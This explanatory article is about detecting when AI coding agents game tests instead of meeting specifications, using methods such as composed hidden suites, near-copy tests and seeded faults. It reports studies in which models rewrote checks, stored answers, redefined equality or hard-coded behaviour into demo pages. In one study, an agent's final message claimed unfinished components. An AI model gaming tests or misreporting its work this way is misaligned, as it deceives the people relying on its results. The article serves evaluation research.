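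In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that the task didn't require. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so correct solutions that used another name failed. A SQL test would have the same flaw if it compared the heading that an engine gives an unnamed `COUNT(*)` column. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.

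OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, close to the 35% that Aggarwal's model-based check flagged. Some tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. Rajan found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified, where incorrect code passed the tests for 14 of 49 sampled tasks.

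*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements its tests assume. For a hidden suite, the tester can record the specification sentences that support each expected result and publish that record once the suite is retired.

### Trying the suite on known programs

Before using the suite on an agent's work, the tester can run it on programs of known quality. The table gives the results to expect from a 42-test suite of strength three for the SQL model.

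| Program | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Reference implementation, run twice | Passes all 42 tests both times |
| Genuine implementations written independently | Pass all 42 |
| A dummy that always returns an empty table | Fails all 42 |
| Lookup table of the visible answers | Fails nearly all |
| Isolated features, with joins and grouping incompatible | Fails at least 12 |
| Reference with a seeded fault of order three or lower | Fails at least one |

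ProgramBench and *ProgramGym* (2026), which builds training tasks of the same kind, run their test suites on the reference and on a dummy. ProgramGym runs the reference twice to find tests whose results depend on chance. If the dummy passes a test, the correct result may be an empty table, and the tester should change the data so that the correct result contains rows.

People or agents writing the genuine implementations should have the specification and the visible tests but not the hidden ones. When one of their programs fails a hidden test, the specification determines whether the program or the test is wrong. Dropping every test that a genuine implementation fails would be a mistake, because these implementations may also have isolated features, and the suite would lose its most important tests.

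A clean result here is only moderate evidence that the suite is fair. If one competent programmer in ten would read a passage differently, there's a 73% chance that none of three implementations reflects that reading. The tester still needs to trace each expected result to the specification.

The figure of 12 for isolated features comes from the strength-three array, which contains each of the four join-grouping pairs at least three times, once with each value of a third factor. If the program fails fewer than 12 tests, either the queries don't contain the combinations the array specifies or the comparison is too lenient.

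The tester checks the array's guarantee with seeded faults, adding code to the reference that returns a wrong result whenever a chosen combination is present, and repeating this for many combinations.

| Order of the seeded fault | Possible combinations | Share that 42 tests should catch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 252 | 100% |
| 3 | 1,512 | 100% |
| 4 | 5,670 | at most 52% |
| 5 | 13,608 | at most 17% |

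The upper limits for orders four and five come from counting combinations. Each test contains 70 four-way combinations, so 42 tests contain at most 2,940 of the 5,670. The actual share should match the suite's measured four-way coverage. Seeding every three-way fault in turn takes about 63,500 queries, which is practical on a small database. The added code should examine the SQL text and the data rather than the row of the array, because otherwise this check will miss mistakes in turning rows into queries.

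Some seeded faults should also imitate plausible programming errors, because a test can include a combination that doesn't affect its result. Row A combines grouping with a limit of three rows, but the sample data has only two departments, so an engine that ignores limits on grouped queries passes even though the array covers that pair. If at least five departments remained after filtering, both kinds of limit in the model would remove rows from the end of the result and expose the fault. Changing the data can change any expected result, so the tester then has to work them all out again and repeat the validation.

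## Telling gaming from honest failure

If the agent's SQL engine passes every visible test but fails a third of a hidden suite that the tester has checked for fairness, it doesn't meet its specification. That is enough to decide whether to accept the engine, but a developer choosing between agents or deciding what to reward in training also needs to know why it failed. Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred about the cause from the gap between visible and hidden test results.

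### What a gap measures

Zhao and colleagues treat any gap above zero as reward hacking, but they also write that isolated SQL features, their example of the most common kind of failure, were not deliberate hacking. They also apply the label to Claude's C Compiler, which had a gap of 14.5 points. The compiler was developed without SpecBench's visible tests, so Claude can't have gamed them. Claude may well have fitted the compiler to the GCC torture suite, but the gap doesn't measure that.

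Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Countdown-Code* that passing the visible tests while failing the hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking", because ordinary bugs have the same effect.

Their own main experiment is an exception. The model gets two files it can edit, one with an arithmetic puzzle, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57, and one with the code that checks the answer. The check is exact, so an honest arithmetic mistake can't pass. A wrong answer passes only if the model has changed the puzzle or the check, which is good evidence of gaming. One trained model rewrote the check to accept everything. Another changed the target from 57 to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

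Ordinary programming tasks lack that property. One exercise from the site LeetCode gives the times of attacks, each poisoning a victim for a fixed number of seconds, and asks for the total time poisoned. A model's solution passed three visible tests in which the attacks never overlapped. For two-second attacks at seconds 1 and 2, the correct answer is 3, but the solution returns 2 because it handles overlaps wrongly. Khalifa and colleagues count this as an honest bug.

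Another program is classed as reward hacking. It returns 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, which were the two tests the model could see, and 0 for everything else. Both programs pass the visible tests and fail on other inputs, so the pass rates can't distinguish them.

Khalifa and colleagues had GPT-5 nano, a language model, read the code and both sets of tests to separate such cases. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human reviewers, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.60 to 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

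### How many hidden failures are honest

EvilGenie (Gabor et al., revised May 2026) gave 154 hard contest problems to Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, holding out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Nine of the problems were ambiguous: their tests accepted only one of several correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test.

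| What the researchers found in the code | Well-posed problems | Ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, too slow or missing an edge case | 4 | 0 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 0 |
| Stored answers | 2 | 5 |

On well-posed problems, only two of the nine failures came from stored answers. Four were honest attempts that each failed just one held-out test. The rest were heuristics, which are harder to classify. These are partial methods that suit the kind of inputs in the tests. For example, a program might search every possibility on small inputs and return a fixed answer on large ones. Nine cases are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that a rule treating every such failure as gaming would wrongly flag some honest programs.

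The held-out tests also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and held-out test. Three of its solutions to well-posed problems contained stored answers, and two of those failed even the visible tests, so a tester who examines only programs with a perfect visible score would overlook them.

Agents stored answers in 22% to 44% of attempts on ambiguous problems, compared with 0% to 2% on well-posed ones. Nine problems are a small sample, but a higher rate on ambiguous problems makes sense because agents could hardly pass some of them without storing answers or changing the tests. Unfair visible tests can apparently cause gaming as well as reject correct programs.

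The researchers preferred a language-model judge to held-out tests. Given each problem and the final code, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on well-posed problems and had no known misses. But the whole comparison contained only 12 true cases of gaming, and people mainly reviewed solutions that some detector had flagged, so a program that fooled every detector would probably have gone unnoticed.

A random split also can't check what composed suites check, because the hidden tests resemble the visible ones. Suppose a SQL engine has forty single-feature tests and the tester hides ten of them at random. None of the forty combines two features, so an engine that fails only when a query uses joins and grouping together passes them all. Contest programs are short and usually have few separate features to combine. EvilGenie is therefore decent evidence that a judge can spot stored answers in a short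 program, but weak evidence about hidden suites built from combinations the visible tests lack.

### Wrong, fitted or deceptive

A tester who finds a gap might claim that the program is wrong, that the agent fitted it to the tests, or that the agent meant to deceive. One fair failing test is enough to prove that the program is wrong.

Fitting takes more evidence, because the tester has to show that the program handles the visible tests better than other inputs of the same kind and difficulty. The tester can check this directly by making a near copy of each visible test, changing details that shouldn't affect how the program works, such as the salary in a filter or the rows in a table. The correct answers change, so stored answers become wrong. An honest program should do about as well on the near copies as on the originals, even if it has bugs. The poisoning program would still pass if the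 attack times moved but didn't overlap, while the program with two stored lists would fail.

A large drop on near copies is better evidence of fitting than a gap on composed tests, because near copies are no harder than the originals. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence against fitting, because an agent can write special code for a whole class of visible inputs, and an engine that implements each feature in isolation passes every near copy of a single-feature test.

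Whether isolated features count as gaming depends partly on the definition. If gaming means only that the code passes the check without meeting the specification, they count regardless of how they arose. If it means that the agent worked towards passing the check instead of meeting the specification, the tester also has to look at how the agent worked.

Deception requires that the agent knew its work fell short and led the user to believe otherwise. No test result can establish that. Any evidence would be in the record of the agent's work and its final message to the user. Khalifa and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, which requires only a loophole, from scheming, in which a model pursues aims that conflict with its designer's intent. One of their records shows a model knowingly gaming a task without hiding it. After failing to solve the puzzle, the model writes that it can override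 the test suite to guarantee a pass, and it adds a comment to the code describing the override.

### Failure profiles

The pattern of failures can narrow down the kind of fault before anyone reads the code. The tester groups the hidden tests by how many features are not at their default value and plots the share of failures in each group.

The next table gives these shares for four faulty SQL engines, calculated over all the queries in the eight-factor model. The first engine is a lookup table that stores the answers to the 17 visible single-feature tests. The second can't combine any two of joins, grouping and subqueries. The third can't combine any join with any grouping. The fourth has one bug, which affects only inner joins with grouping by one column.

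| Active features | Lookup table | Three features isolated | Joins and grouping isolated | One faulty pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 11% | 3% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 21% | 5% |
| 5 | 100% | 71% | 36% | 9% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 54% | 13% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 19% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The lookup table fails as soon as a query goes beyond the visible tests. Isolated features fail more often as queries become denser. If k of the eight features are active, a join and a grouping are both among them with probability

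$$\frac{k(k-1)}{56}$$

The single bug's curve has the same shape but is a quarter as high, because only one of the four kinds of join with grouping triggers it. A rising curve therefore doesn't prove that features are isolated, and the tester also has to check how high it rises. Some honest bugs disappear in queries with many features. For example, if this one occurred only in queries without a filter, no query with all eight features would trigger it.

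A profile needs tests at several densities, because the first three engines would all fail every test in a suite of only eight-feature queries. Twenty queries at each of two, four, six and eight active features would usually be enough to tell these engines apart. The lookup table would fail all 80. The engine with joins and grouping isolated would fail about 1, 4, 11 and 20 at the four densities, and the engine with the single bug would fail about 0, 1, 3 and 5.

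The profile can't show how a fault arose, since a hurried human programmer could have written any of the last three engines. It also can't distinguish the lookup table from an engine in which no two features work together, but the near copies can.

### Finding the combination responsible

One fault can make many tests fail, so the tester needs to find which combinations are responsible. Dougherty and colleagues point out that a covering array alone doesn't identify them.

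Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) use a shopping app as an example. An order has a price (\$50, \$500 or \$1,000), an address (domestic or international), a delivery time (same day, two days or seven days) and one of four payment methods. Without the app's constraints, their covering array for pairs has 13 tests. Suppose only test 2 fails. It is a domestic \$50 order with seven-day delivery, paid by PayPal, and it contains six pairs of values. Three of these pairs also appear in tests that passed, which rules them out as the cause, but the other three appear only in test 2.

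Two other kinds of array make the remaining suspects distinguishable. In a locating array, every pair appears in a different set of tests. In a detecting array, no pair's set of tests lies wholly inside another's. If $\rho(T)$ is the set of tests that contain the pair T, the two conditions for any different pairs $T_1$ and $T_2$ are

$$\rho(T_1) \neq \rho(T_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho(T_1) \not\subseteq \rho(T_2)$$

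These versions assume one faulty pair. The table lists which tests in Jin and colleagues' arrays would fail for each of the three suspects.

| Faulty pair | Covering array (13 tests) | Locating array (19 tests) | Detecting array (24 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$50, seven-day delivery | 2 | 5, 6 | 4, 7, 8 |
| \$50, PayPal | 2 | 3, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Seven-day delivery, PayPal | 2 | 6 | 8, 12 |

The locating array gives each suspect pair its own pattern of failures, but it can miss a fault when two pairs are faulty. If the first and last pairs in the table are both faulty, tests 5 and 6 of the locating array fail, just as they would if only the first pair were faulty, so the tester misses the last pair. In the detecting array, tests 4, 7, 8 and 12 fail. Every other pair appears in a passing test and is ruled out, which leaves only the two faulty pairs.

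That works here, but it isn't guaranteed to work when there are more faults than the array was designed for. Jin and colleagues note that a detecting array never rules out a faulty pair, no matter how many there are. But it can fail to rule out pairs that aren't faulty.

Programs whose features don't work together have many faulty pairs. For example, the engine that can't combine joins, grouping and subqueries has twelve. Arrays that locate several faults at once are hard to construct. For 20 three-valued factors, Dougherty and colleagues count 1,710 pairs and about 1.46 million ways to choose two of them. Checking that every such choice produces a different pattern of failing tests takes more than a trillion comparisons.

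An adaptive search is usually simpler for a finished program, because the tester can rerun the program as often as necessary. The tester starts from a failing query and sets one feature back to its default, restoring it only if the query then passes, and does the same for each of the other features in turn. For a query with all eight features active, this takes eight extra runs and leaves a small combination in which every feature is necessary for the failure.

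If that leaves an inner join with grouping by one column, the tester can also run the other three kinds of join with grouping. If all four fail, the agent probably never connected joins to grouping. If only one fails, the cause is more likely a mistake limited to that kind of join, or special-case code that the agent wrote for the other three.

This search needs results that don't change from run to run. For systems with random variation, Dougherty and colleagues recommend fixed suites that repeat each combination several times. Constraints can also make it impossible to tell two possible causes of a failure apart. *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (Jin and Tsuchiya, 2018) describes a phone whose constraints require every design with a 2-megapixel camera to have a 16-million-colour display and no email viewer. If those phones fail, no test that satisfies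 the constraints can show whether the camera conflicts with the display or with the missing viewer.

### Gaps measured on a few tests

SpecBench's SQL task has 11 held-out tests. An engine that passes all the visible tests but only four of these 11 has a gap of 64 percentage points. If the 11 were a random sample of composed queries, the 95% confidence interval for the engine's true pass rate on such queries would run from 11% to 69%, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 31 to 89 points. An engine that passed all 11 could still fail on up to 24% of such queries.

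A larger hidden test suite measures the gap more precisely, but it also makes a rule that treats any positive gap as gaming more likely to flag an honest, imperfect engine. Suppose such an engine passes every visible test but fails on 5% of composed queries. If failures are independent, it has a 43% chance of failing at least one of 11 hidden tests, and a 99% chance with 93 tests, SpecBench's average.

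Failures often aren't independent, because several tests may contain the same faulty combination. Seven failures with one cause are much weaker evidence of a badly built program than seven with different causes.

These intervals don't apply to a covering array, whose rows aren't a random sample. The array is good for finding faults, but a tester who wants to estimate how often the engine fails should draw random queries at a stated density. About 400 queries are enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

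### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) avoids the problem of honest bugs by making the visible tests contradict the specification. A task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. The researchers told agents to prioritize the specification over the tests, so passing such a test shows that the agent violated the specification.

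A language model altered the tests in two existing benchmarks. In the "one-off" version it changed one expected result, and in the "conflicting" version it added a test that contradicted an existing one. For tasks from SWE-bench, which contains real bugs in large projects, the researchers discarded any altered test that the known fix or an empty change passed.

The strongest model tested, GPT-5, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for them. More inventive solutions redefined equality, or counted the calls to a function so that it could return two different outputs for the same input.

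On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time when strict instructions told it to stop and report any flawed test. The models are from 2025, so these rates are probably out of date, but the design still works.

A tester can do separate runs with one false test added to the visible suite, such as a query limited to three rows whose expected result has four. An engine can pass that test only by treating the query as a special case. The result is evidence of the agent's tendencies, but it can't settle whether a program from an ordinary run is gamed.

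The method has a few weaknesses. Gabor and colleagues argue that correcting a wrong test may be desirable, even against instructions. They also found much more cheating on their ambiguous problems than ImpossibleBench found on contest problems. For GPT-5, the rates were about 44% and almost zero. They suggest that models may be more willing to store a correct but arbitrary answer than a plainly wrong one. A few agents also passed impossible tasks without seeing the tests, mostly by writing general code that allowed for unexpected requirements.

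### Runs with and without the visible tests

The most direct way to show that visible tests changed an agent's work is to remove them. The tester gives the same agent the same specification and budget in several runs, half with the visible tests and half without. The tester then runs the single-feature and composed tests on the code from both groups.

| Runs | Single-feature tests | Composed tests | Gap |
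|---|---|---|---|
| Without the visible tests | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| With them, first possible result | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| With them, second possible result | 100% | 60% | 40 points |

The gap of 10 points without access measures how much harder the composed tests are, since those agents had no tests to fit. In the first possible result, access to the tests helped the agent write a better engine. In the second, it raised only the score the agent could see, so about 30 of the 40 points come from access.

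Even that doesn't prove special-casing, because the agent may have repaired each feature honestly while a missing connection between features kept the composed score down. If the composed score fell below 60%, that would be stronger evidence that trying to pass the tests had displaced other work. The specification also has to describe the input and output formats completely, or the agents without tests will fail for trivial reasons.

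All three versions of SpecBench's visible suite gave the agent some tests, so that experiment has no baseline in which the agent sees none. ImpossibleBench included runs with hidden tests. In those runs, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Hiding the tests is therefore more useful as a comparison than as a way to get good software.

### A library that nothing used

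Yanuo Ma, Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Ben Schultz of Microsoft made such a comparison in *Building to the Test* (June 2026). They asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for Angular, a web framework. The specification was a working version of the table written for another framework. The 222 tests checked the table's behaviour in a web browser, so they needed a demo page that displayed it. There were 18 runs, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent's model and nine with GPT-5.5.

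In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. It produced real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12, it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. In one of these runs, the agent never used the tests, and its library passed 161. The libraries from the other 11 passed 221 or 222.

The researchers then examined four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven of the eleven near-perfect runs, the agent had written the behaviour of at least one part directly into the demo page. The library either had no working code for that part or had code that the demo never called and the tests therefore never checked.

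To confirm this, the researchers replaced a library function with one that did nothing and reran the tests. In one Claude run, disabling the resizing code cut the number of passing resizing tests from 29 to 17, so the demo depended on the library. In a GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests still passed after the same change. Disabling any of the twelve apparently unused parts changed nothing, while disabling three parts that the demos did use always caused failures.

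No choice of inputs through that demo could have revealed the problem, so a covering array of any strength would have missed it.

The study covers one task and two models, so it can't show how common this is. The comparison between the groups is also imperfect, because the six runs without tests came without demos and the researchers wrote demos that naturally called the library. Still, the libraries from those runs contained working code for nearly all of the four parts, whereas one agent with access to the tests wrote a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

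That agent's final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished components. Another agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Ma and colleagues discuss two explanations, that the agents knowingly worked to the tests or that they failed to notice what was missing. Knowingly working to the tests fits the plan better, but failing to notice the gaps could explain the confident final messages. The researchers could read only summaries of the models' reasoning, which aren't enough to establish deception.

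### When to look inside the program

A tester has to examine the code, or interfere with it, when the specification requires something that outputs can't show. For example, outputs can't show whether other programs can reuse a library, or whether a SQL engine runs queries itself instead of calling a database already installed on the machine. The tester also has to do this when the tests reach the program through a layer the agent wrote, or when the program might recognize that it is being tested.

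Some of these checks are quick. The tester can write a small program that calls the library directly and run the hidden suite through it. Disabling the engine's code for reading queries should make every query fail, and if some still succeed, other code is answering them. Searching the code for values from the visible tests often finds stored answers, although a simple search would have missed the ones in Codex's compiler, which stored hashes of its inputs.

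Language models can do the first review, but they are less reliable on larger programs. In ImpossibleBench, model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. A clean review of a large program is therefore weak evidence by itself. Disabling a component and rerunning the tests is a better way to find out whether the program uses it.
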